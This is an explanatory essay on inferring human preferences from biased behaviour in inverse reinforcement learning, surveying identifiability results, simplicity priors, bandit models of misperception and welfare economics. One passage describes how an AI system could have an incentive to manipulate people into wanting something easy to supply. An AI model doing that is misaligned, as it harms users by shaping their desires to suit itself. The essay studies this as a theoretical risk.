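A learner's conclusions also depend on when the observations stop. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, so a learner that assumes rationality plus noise treats each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care about finishing. After six days it is very confident of this mistaken conclusion. When she finishes on day nine, its estimate returns almost to where it began, because it can explain the whole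 sequence only by assuming a great deal of noise. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to immediate costs, never became confident that she didn't care.

In all these cases a new situation would eventually expose the error, but Steinhardt and Evans think this doesn't always happen. Their example is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in almost any test, and would do harm only when a system acted on it, for example by offering him cigarettes.

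### How accurate the planner has to be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a learner that chooses the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed planner. They measured the planner's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

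Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed planner by as little as you like, and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who strongly overvalues the actions that appear in the data. In their example, the possible actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the learner sees a single action, 1. It infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers but has an irrational attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but it contains the one observed action. Hong and colleagues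 regard this as possible but unlikely, since people's biases are not chosen to match the data.

Their more reassuring result limits the error on average. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed planner's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

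The right-hand side averages the planner's error over the situations the person actually gets into, at the true reward. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the model is worthwhile. The result requires that the reward function be identifiable from a correct planner's behaviour and that both planners be "strongly log-concave", with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, this second condition means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The second condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

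A learner can stay within the limit and still be badly wrong. In the running example, the person picks the café 32.25% of the time, while the noisy-rational model predicts 75% at the true reward, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.40. If the conditions hold with $c = 0.1875$, the value the noisy-rational formula gives over the relevant range, the inferred lead could be off by up to 2.1. It is actually off by 1.84, which is enough to reverse the preference.

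Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three small grid worlds and a video game about landing a spacecraft. In the grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous path to a goal worth 3. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others cared too little about the future. In the game, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from the behaviour of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, smaller errors in the assumed planner went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

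In a test on real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started from a model of a near-perfect pilot. As they mixed in more of the imitation program, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the improvement depended on a model of the players' actual behaviour, recorded in a task where the researchers knew the goal. A learner that has only biased records has no such model to mix in.

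### Tiny errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. In 2022 they proved that a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much less a later reward counts, isn't guaranteed to find exactly the right behaviour, but they expected it to come close. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that it isn't guaranteed to come close either.

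The distance between two reward functions measures how differently they rank courses of action. It is 0 if they give the same ranking, 1 if they give opposite rankings and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 9,900 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts as 9,900, so the two cancel and the person behaves as if the room were worth nothing. At 0.991, the penalty counts as 9,910, so entering the room has a net value of −10. A learner whose discount factor is off by 0.001 could miss a strong dislike of the room, and it could miss a stronger one if the rewards and penalties were larger.

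Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight error in the observed behaviour can, in the worst case, reverse the inferred ranking almost completely. This applies to any planner in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, including the noisy-rational one. For example, a person picks the café 50.25% of the time if its lead is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if the doughnut shop leads by the same amount, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. This mistake could matter a great deal to the person, because someone who cares strongly but chooses carelessly would produce the same percentages as someone who barely cares.

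### Where the assumptions differ

The two groups disagree most plainly about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in it produces a limited error in the planner, and therefore in the reward. Skalse and Abate find that no error is small enough to guarantee this. Both results are correct because Hong and colleagues, to separate misspecification from identifiability, assume that the data would determine a single reward function. This excludes cases like the room whose payments cancel. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real tasks, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds.

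The experiments can't settle this, because the learner had to infer only one number in each, the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the pad in the game, which left little room for large rewards to cancel out and go unnoticed. The proven limit is also loose. In a grid world with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.97 mistaken for 0.98, it allows a KL divergence of 500, more than a thousand times the divergence that reversed the preference for the café. The measured errors were much smaller than the limit allows, so the reassurance comes mainly from the experiments.

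The groups also measure the error in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters, which can mislead. A reward that favours the café by 0.1 is only 0.2 away from one that favours the doughnut by 0.1, but the best choices are opposite, while rewards that favour the café by 1 and by 10 are far apart but have the same best choice. Skalse and Abate avoid this problem by comparing rankings, but they count a planner as unsafe if it fails for even one possible reward function, however strange. They acknowledge that a learner with good reason to exclude strange candidates might do better. Their 2022 paper gives an extreme example in which only one step in the task carries any reward, so a wrong discount factor does no harm. However, it is difficult to exclude candidates without also excluding the true reward function.

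*Supervised Reward Inference* cites both groups for the claim that reward inference can be highly brittle. The claim fits the worst cases, but Hong and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own results.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant when nearly every recorded choice is biased. It concerns planners that are almost right, and the noisy-rational model differs greatly from how a tempted person behaves. Even the optimistic result guarantees little when the planner's error is large.

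Newer guarantees have the same limitation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal and whose behaviour therefore fits a reward function close to the true one. With enough data, the learned reward function works about as well in new surroundings as the demonstrator would. In the running example, however, the behaviour fits a doughnut lead of 0.74, which is far from the true value. Even a system that did as well as the demonstrator would take the person to the doughnut shop most days.

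*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) examines feedback that is unreliable only in certain contexts. It describes two possible worlds that differ in people's values only in those contexts and produce almost the same feedback, so a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably tell them apart. The learner can do so if it knows which contexts are affected and can ask its questions there. In the unlabelled version of the running example, the learner knows neither which meals were chosen under temptation nor what the person would have said about them on reflection.

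## Why biased behaviour does not identify preferences without further assumptions

A learner that knows people are biased could try to infer the planner as well as the reward function, by searching for the pair that best explains the behaviour. But many pairs explain it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this even for a learner that already knows what the person would do in every situation and what effect each action would have. Such a learner can already predict the person perfectly, so observing more behaviour would not help it choose between the pairs.

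### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every reward function $R$ and every policy $\pi$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. They prove this by choosing the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

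In the running example, a learner with unlimited data would know that the person picks the café 75% of the time on reflection and 30% of the time when tempted. With $\alpha = 1$, at least six accounts of the person fit these percentages exactly.

| Account of the person | Café's lead in reward | How the planner works |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted café-lover | 1.10 | Noisily rational on reflection; temptation pushes towards doughnuts |
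| Dutiful doughnut-lover | −0.85 | Noisily rational when tempted; ordering ahead pushes towards the café |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Ignores the reward and produces 75% and 30% |
| Always wants what they choose | 1.10 on reflection, −0.85 when tempted | Noisily rational at all times |
| Always chooses what they dislike | −1.10 on reflection, 0.85 when tempted | Favours the worse option at all times |
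| Café-hater | −1.10 | The tempted café-lover's planner, but aiming at the opposite of the reward |

Only the tempted café-lover matches the stipulation behind the example, and no number of further meals would favour that account over the others.

This ambiguity differs from those IRL researchers already knew about. Shifts and rescalings of the reward function are harmless. A single task may also reveal too little about what even a perfectly rational person wants, but observing optimal behaviour in enough different tasks solves that problem. More tasks don't necessarily help when the planner is unknown, because the person could be biased in all of them.

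The problem also appears in the Bayesian version of IRL. To work out how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the learner has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

A learner can't identify preferences from behaviour without $P(p)$, an initial weight on each planner, and the behaviour doesn't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

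They also give an example in which the competing explanations are less contrived. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet the call is consistent with both. An observer who could inspect how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but with a real person that would require knowing what her brain activity refers to.

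The same ambiguity arises when a system has influenced the person. If someone buys a product after seeing manipulative advertisements, the advertisements may have made them want it, or may have overridden their judgement without changing what they want. Both accounts fit everything the person does before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system could have a reason to exploit this ambiguity. Even if it gives the first account a low probability, it may still expect to gain by manipulating people into wanting something very easy to supply.

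### How much an ignorant learner can lose

Although the learner can't tell which reward function is right, it might hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. The usual measure of its loss is *regret*, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy it follows:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\pi$ the learner follows,

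$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Under some reward function, the learner's policy has at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, pair each reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. The policy loses under $-R$ whatever it gains under $R$, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that gap or more.

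For a single meal at one of two places, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2, from picking a place worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A learner that always picks the café could lose that much. One that tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The bound describes the worst case over all reward functions, including very strange ones. A learner could do better if it had a good reason to dismiss $-R$. In other areas of machine learning, that reason is usually a preference for simple explanations.

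### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Infinitely many rules continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect 10 because it follows from the simplest rule. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then show that the simplest pairs include three absurd ones, which they call degenerate:

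- an *indifferent planner*, which produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else;
- an *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function $-R_\pi$.

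In the running example, these are the creature of habit, the person who always wants what they choose, and the person who always chooses what they dislike. A system that acted on the indifferent pair would have no reason to choose one action over another. With the greedy pair it would copy the person, including their choice of doughnuts, and with the anti-greedy pair it would do anything except what the person does. In a talk on the result, Armstrong described the greedy pair as the theory that every decision we make is the best one we could have made.

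The proof has two steps. First, any program that produces a pair $(p, R)$ fitting the person's behaviour becomes a program for that behaviour with one more instruction that applies $p$ to $R$. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Second, a program for the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these instructions would be to reward whatever the behaviour program outputs and to choose the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant $c$ of the shortest possible length.

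A similar argument applies to the café-hater. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that acts on each reward function as $p$ would act on its negative. The pair $(-p, -R)$ then produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes very little code, so a learner that favours simple explanations has no good reason to prefer the person's true reward function to its negative.

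These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few extra instructions be short, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

Pairs of comparable length can also get different weights. A learner with this kind of simplicity prior typically halves a pair's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The learner could therefore strongly favour the right sign or the wrong one. But if the difference came only from how the language handles minus signs, it would not be evidence about the person.

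Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't affect the indifferent pair. It might seem to penalise the greedy pair, since the planner has to check every possible action against the behaviour program, but they sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's code could avoid the extra work. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

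### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, which fits human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over the right one. They describe their arguments for the conjecture as mostly qualitative.

The argument starts with how much detail a reasonable account would need. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify how strong it is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the person's behaviour already contains these details, so the need to specify them shows only that people are complicated. The conjecture requires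 the reasonable pair to contain a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people assess their own values. An account of someone's biases therefore depends partly on who wrote it and when.

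This is good evidence that behaviour doesn't determine a single reasonable account, but it doesn't show that choosing one takes much information. If a short program could list a thousand acceptable accounts, picking one would take only about ten more bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method for separating values from mistakes, which they consider evidence but not proof.

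The conjecture could be false. The shortest program that predicts a person may work by representing what they want and how they tend to go wrong, which would make the reasonable pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. But the theorems would still hold, so the learner would face a near-tie in simplicity between the reasonable pair, the three degenerate pairs and a pair that reverses the person's true preferences.

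Shah and colleagues tested something close to this on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah said that a neural network trained only to reproduce the behaviour found a planner and a reward function that together reproduced it. Optimising the inferred reward function then earned about zero true reward on average, which is what the researchers would expect from a reward function chosen at random. Shah notes that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so this was also a test of whether simplicity helps, though a rough one, because this tendency differs from Kolmogorov complexity.

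People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorems apply to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asks it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" problem because a real learner would have far less data and computing power, yet he considers it far from solved.

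The table contains the person's answer to every question anyone could ask, in every mood and after every argument, because a question is something a person can observe. In the running example, it would include what the person says about doughnuts before lunch, after lunch and the next morning. If those answers conflict, the learner still has to decide which ones to trust.

Christiano argues that if a system only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model just copies the expert. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so that it can leave them out. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". Greater predictive accuracy can't provide it, because a model that treats the doughnuts as a mistake makes the same predictions as one that treats them as a preference.

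He also doubts that scientists will settle the matter by discovering what the brain is trying to achieve. He thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a system to pursue on their behalf. He expects that fully describing how people depart from rationality will be no easier than fully describing how they behave.

Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is nearly right. He thinks it probably can't work for designing a city or running a company. He argues for this but doesn't prove it, and a learner that needed only a rough idea of someone's values might manage with a rough model of their mistakes. Even a rough idea requires some assumption, though, because the café-hater account fits the whole table and is as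 far from the truth as possible.

### A person who misperceives outcomes

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however absurd, but the problem can persist even when the learner considers only realistic ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a learner that is unsure only about how good the options are and whether the person has one particular bias, and otherwise knows exactly how the person makes decisions.

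In the model, a person repeatedly chooses among several options, where option $k$ succeeds with probability $\mu_k$. The person learns by Thompson sampling. They keep a range of plausible success rates for each option, draw one value at random from each range and choose the option with the highest draw. As evidence builds up, they increasingly choose the options that seem best.

The bias affects how the person perceives results. They see a success as a success with probability $u$, and they mistake a failure for a success with probability $v$. These probabilities never change, so Biechy and colleagues call the bias *static*. The rate at which the person perceives successes is then

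$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1-\mu_k) = v + (u-v)\mu_k$$

Since the person learns only from what they perceive, they behave exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the true success rates are $\nu_k$. Biechy and colleagues prove that every sequence of choices, of any length, has the same probability in both cases. The two people start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. They then perceive a success with the same probability, so they are equally likely to reach any given set of beliefs, and this continues in every later round. No method that uses only the choices can therefore do better than guessing which person made them.

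Suppose that a success is a satisfying meal, and that the doughnut shop provides one 20% of the time and the café 60% of the time. If $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.7$, the perceived success rates are

$$\nu_{\text{doughnut}} = 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62 \qquad \nu_{\text{café}} = 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.46$$

The order has reversed. This person will come to favour the doughnut shop, and a learner will observe exactly the same behaviour as if the doughnut shop really were better.

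A static bias that is the same for every option reverses the order only when $u$ is smaller than $v$, a very severe distortion in which the person perceives success more often after a failure than after a success. When $u$ is larger than $v$, the person still comes to favour the better option, although the differences between options look smaller than they are. A bias that differs between options can reverse the order even when $u$ is larger than $v$ for each of them. Suppose the person never mistakes a bad meal for a good one at either place, and notices every good meal at the doughnut shop but only 30% of those at the café. The perceived rates are then 20% for the doughnut shop and 18% for the café, so the order reverses again and the same proof applies.

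Biechy and colleagues' result also depends on the assumption that the observer sees the person's choices but neither the real outcomes nor the perceived ones. They argue that real systems usually can't observe how well things turned out for someone, and that a system that relied on the person's own reports might reinforce the bias it was looking for. Their simulations confirm that an observer who did see the outcomes could separate the two people. Someone studying gamblers, for example, might have a record of every win and loss. But to use that record to measure what is good for a gambler, the observer has to make the normative assumption that the gambler values winning.

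Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated choices, including a case with $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$. Standard classification programs identified the biased person about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't measure how common such biases are in real people.

### What an intervention can expose

An observer that can change the results of a person's choices can get more evidence about their preferences. Biechy and colleagues study one such intervention, making an option fail every time the person chooses it. An unbiased person soon gives up on the option, but whether a biased person does depends on the bias.

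The intervention works well against a form of confirmation bias in which people notice every success but overlook more failures as they grow more confident in an option. In a simulation of this bias with four options, 46% of the simulated people settled permanently on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. They had started with a more favourable opinion of the worse option. Someone observing a thousand identical choices would naturally take them as strong evidence of a preference.

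For this bias, Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one with any desired accuracy by forcing a long enough run of failures, provided the person is confident enough in the option when the test starts. In one case, their formula guaranteed this after 260 failures, but in simulation 16 were enough to identify the bias 95% of the time when the observer also dictated the choice. When people could choose freely and the observer only made the tested option fail, the same accuracy took 27 rounds, and an unbiased person failed about ten times before switching to another option.

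These numbers come from an extreme bias. Under Biechy and colleagues' definition, the simulated person initially overlooks more than 99.9% of failures. When they weakened the bias so that the person initially noticed about one failure in nine, the version with dictated choices reached 95% accuracy in 24 rounds, while the version with free choice didn't reach it within 600.

Forced failures can't expose a static bias with $v = 0$, where the person misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. The biased and unbiased people both perceive every forced failure correctly, so they continue to act alike. This limitation is not too serious if the bias is the same for every option, because a biased person who notices at least some successes still ranks the options correctly. It matters more for someone who overlooks good meals only at the café, because their ranking is then reversed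 and forced failures still can't expose the bias.

When $v$ is above zero, forced failures do break the equivalence, because the person with $v = 0.7$ would perceive 70% of them as successes and might keep going back. But Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many failures the observer would need, and they leave open which interventions would work best and whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias. They conclude that systems need to intervene to tell preferences from biases, but they haven't shown this for confirmation bias, the only bias for which they prove how long an intervention takes.

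The paper advises against using the test on real users because 16 failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and because systems should never fabricate results. It also doesn't try the method on human participants, whose choices may reflect habit, attitudes to risk or changing goals.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, whose ideal learner already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. Interventions help in Biechy and colleagues' model because the observer assumes that only two kinds of person are possible. Outside that model, someone who returns to a restaurant after 16 bad meals might do so out of loyalty to the owner.

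### What one trusted case changes

Suppose the learner also knows what the person really values in one task. In the running example, somebody might have judged the orders placed the evening before to be free of mistakes, so the learner knows that the café's true lead in those orders is 1.10. This rules out the café-hater's reversed reward function for that task, along with the creature of habit, the dutiful doughnut-lover and the person who always chooses what they dislike. The tempted café-lover and the person who always wants what they choose remain, because they have the same preferences the evening before and differ only in what they want when hungry. A single trusted choice would reveal less than a known reward, because unbiased choices are still noisy.

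The learner needs the transfer assumption to apply what it has learned to other tasks, even if it has enough tasks with known rewards to estimate the planner. In his interview with Filan, Shah said that he could not formally define "the same planner", because one can always define a planner that does one thing in one environment and something else in another. Technically, a single planner could pursue the person's values in the trusted task and work against them everywhere else. Shah's answer is to assume that one reasonably simple planner operates across all the tasks. He compares this to assuming that the past is a guide to the future, which nobody can prove either.

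A preference for simple explanations helps more when there is a trusted case. A planner that reverses the person's values everywhere except in the trusted task needs extra instructions to identify that task, which gives the learner some reason to reject it. But the explanation that the person always wants what they choose is as simple as before and fits the trusted case. To reject it, the learner has to assume that hunger and the smell of doughnuts don't change what the person values.

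## Which choices can be trusted, and how to obtain more of them

A café order placed the evening before and a doughnut bought at noon are recorded in the same way: an item, a time and a place. Neither record shows whether the choice was unbiased, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that observing more behaviour wouldn't show it either. Someone has to decide which choices to trust, and that decision is a normative assumption. The running example stipulates which choices to trust, but a designer working with real people needs a rule, and every rule in common use fails in some cases.

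### Tests for an unbiased choice

The least controversial rule is to trust people's choices only when they understood their options. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behaviour is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel would set such choices aside and look at what the same people do when they are paying attention. They would also set aside a choice if a simple test showed that the person had missed a crucial fact.

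They extend this rule to addiction. They argue from neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for predicting rewards malfunction when the person encounters cues associated with the drug, so they would trust choices made away from those cues. The smell of doughnuts might have a similar effect, but a designer would need evidence that it distorts the person's predictions and doesn't just make them want a doughnut.

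A well-informed person's choices can still depend on irrelevant influences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe, so his choice may also depend on the display. The thought experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

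Another rule is to trust a choice only if it stays the same when irrelevant features of the presentation change. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. At $5, the typical seller would keep the mug and the typical chooser would take the money. Under this rule, we would trust neither choice, but we still wouldn't know which group was mistaken.

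A choice can also pass this test and still be biased. Someone who wrongly believes the café has closed will go to the doughnut shop however the menus are presented.

A designer could instead ask people whether they endorse their choices after thinking about them. Infante and colleagues discuss a case in which the decision theorist Leonard Savage did this with his own answers to a version of the Allais paradox:

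| Situation | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| High chance of winning | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Low chance of winning | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred the safer gamble when the chance of winning was high and the riskier one when it was low. Expected utility theory, which he defended, rules this combination out. If $u$ is the utility of a prize and winning nothing has utility zero, preferring the safer gamble in either situation requires

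$$0.11\,u(\$500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(\$2{,}500{,}000)$$

Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that only 11 of them affected the decision. He then asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched to the safer gamble in the low-chance situation and concluded that he had corrected an error.

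Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this reasoning leads to the only correct answer. Someone else who accepted the same theory could have been surer of their answer in the low-chance situation and changed their answer in the other. Savage also admitted that his original answers still attracted him. So the answers a person endorses may depend on which question they happen to use to settle the conflict.

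The reflective orders in the running example rely on the further rule of trusting choices that people make calmly and in advance. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. The researchers separately varied the time of day when workers chose and the time when the snack would arrive. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Their hunger when choosing still affected the decision, even a week ahead. A café order placed the evening before is therefore more trustworthy if the person has already had dinner.

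People also disagree about whether choices made in advance are better. Bernheim and Rangel note that some would trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't yet interfered, while others think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Asking the person which of their choices should count doesn't resolve this, because they would have to answer before the moment of temptation, and their answer would be another choice made in advance.

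Bernheim and Rangel argue against simply trusting whatever the person does most often, because the conditions in which people choose best may be rare, as they are in the running example.

### Ranking options by the trusted choices

Bernheim and Rangel show what follows once someone has decided which choices to trust. They describe each choice by the set of options $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person does but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Typical examples are the default, how the options are presented, and when the person chooses.

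To decide what counts as ancillary, they suggest imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person chooses doesn't mean the same thing when someone else is choosing, so the time of ordering in the running example is ancillary. They treat how hungry the person is when they eat as part of the option, because a doughnut may be worth more to a hungry person.

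The analyst next selects a set $G$ of *welfare-relevant* choice situations, meaning those that should guide judgements about what is better for the person. If $C(X,d)$ contains the options the person is willing to choose in a situation, $x$ ranks above $y$ when

$$y \notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

Here, $x$ ranks above $y$ if the person never picks $y$ in a trusted situation where they could have had $x$. This ranking can't contain a cycle. If $a$ ranked above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$, a person offered all three would choose none of them. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling a trusted choice.

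Conflicting choices leave gaps in the ranking. In one example, a shopper picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. If the analyst trusts both choices, they can't rank strawberry jam above or below buying nothing.

Discarding a suspect choice can fill such a gap. For example, we can treat the median valuations of the mug as if they came from one person. If the analyst trusts both versions of the question, the mug ranks above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but it can't be ranked against the sums in between. If the analyst discards the selling version, the mug ranks above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $3.12.

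In the running example, the person sometimes picks each place in both conditions, so the definition would never rank either above the other. We can change the example slightly by counting only the place they pick more than half the time in each condition.

| Choices the analyst trusts | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Reflective and tempted | None |
| Reflective only | Café above doughnut shop |
| Tempted only | Doughnut shop above café |
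| Neither | No basis for one |

The number of choices of each kind doesn't affect this table. The ranking depends entirely on which choices the analyst discards, so anyone who disputes discarding the tempted choices can also dispute the conclusion that the café is better. Bernheim and Rangel recommend provisionally marking doubtful choices as suspect, then checking whether putting them back changes the conclusions.

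They also prove that when people depart only slightly from standard rational choice, the ranking from their method comes close to the usual one. This offers little reassurance to an analyst who suspects that nearly all the observed choices are biased. The method also requires at least one trusted situation for every finite set of options, and ten restaurants form 1,013 sets of two or more. A reliable model of the person could predict the missing choices, but a learner with 50 trusted choices would struggle to build one.

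Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice is not a sufficient guide when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as they may be for someone with dementia. They suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect. The analyst must then assume that the person wants the same things as these people, which may be false. The same doubt applies when the analyst infers other people's preferences from those who choose consistently regardless of how the options are presented.

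### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

So far we have assumed that the person has a preference that their biases obscure. Infante and colleagues challenge this assumption by criticising what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes.

In their view, this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell's errors, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form complete and consistent preferences. Some economists identify this agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind. Infante and colleagues reply that this part evolved later, to support quick and automatic thinking, so it may be unable to form a full set of preferences by itself.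 If so, Joe may have no preference between cake and fruit until he sees the counter, and removing the effect of the display would leave no preference for a learner to recover.

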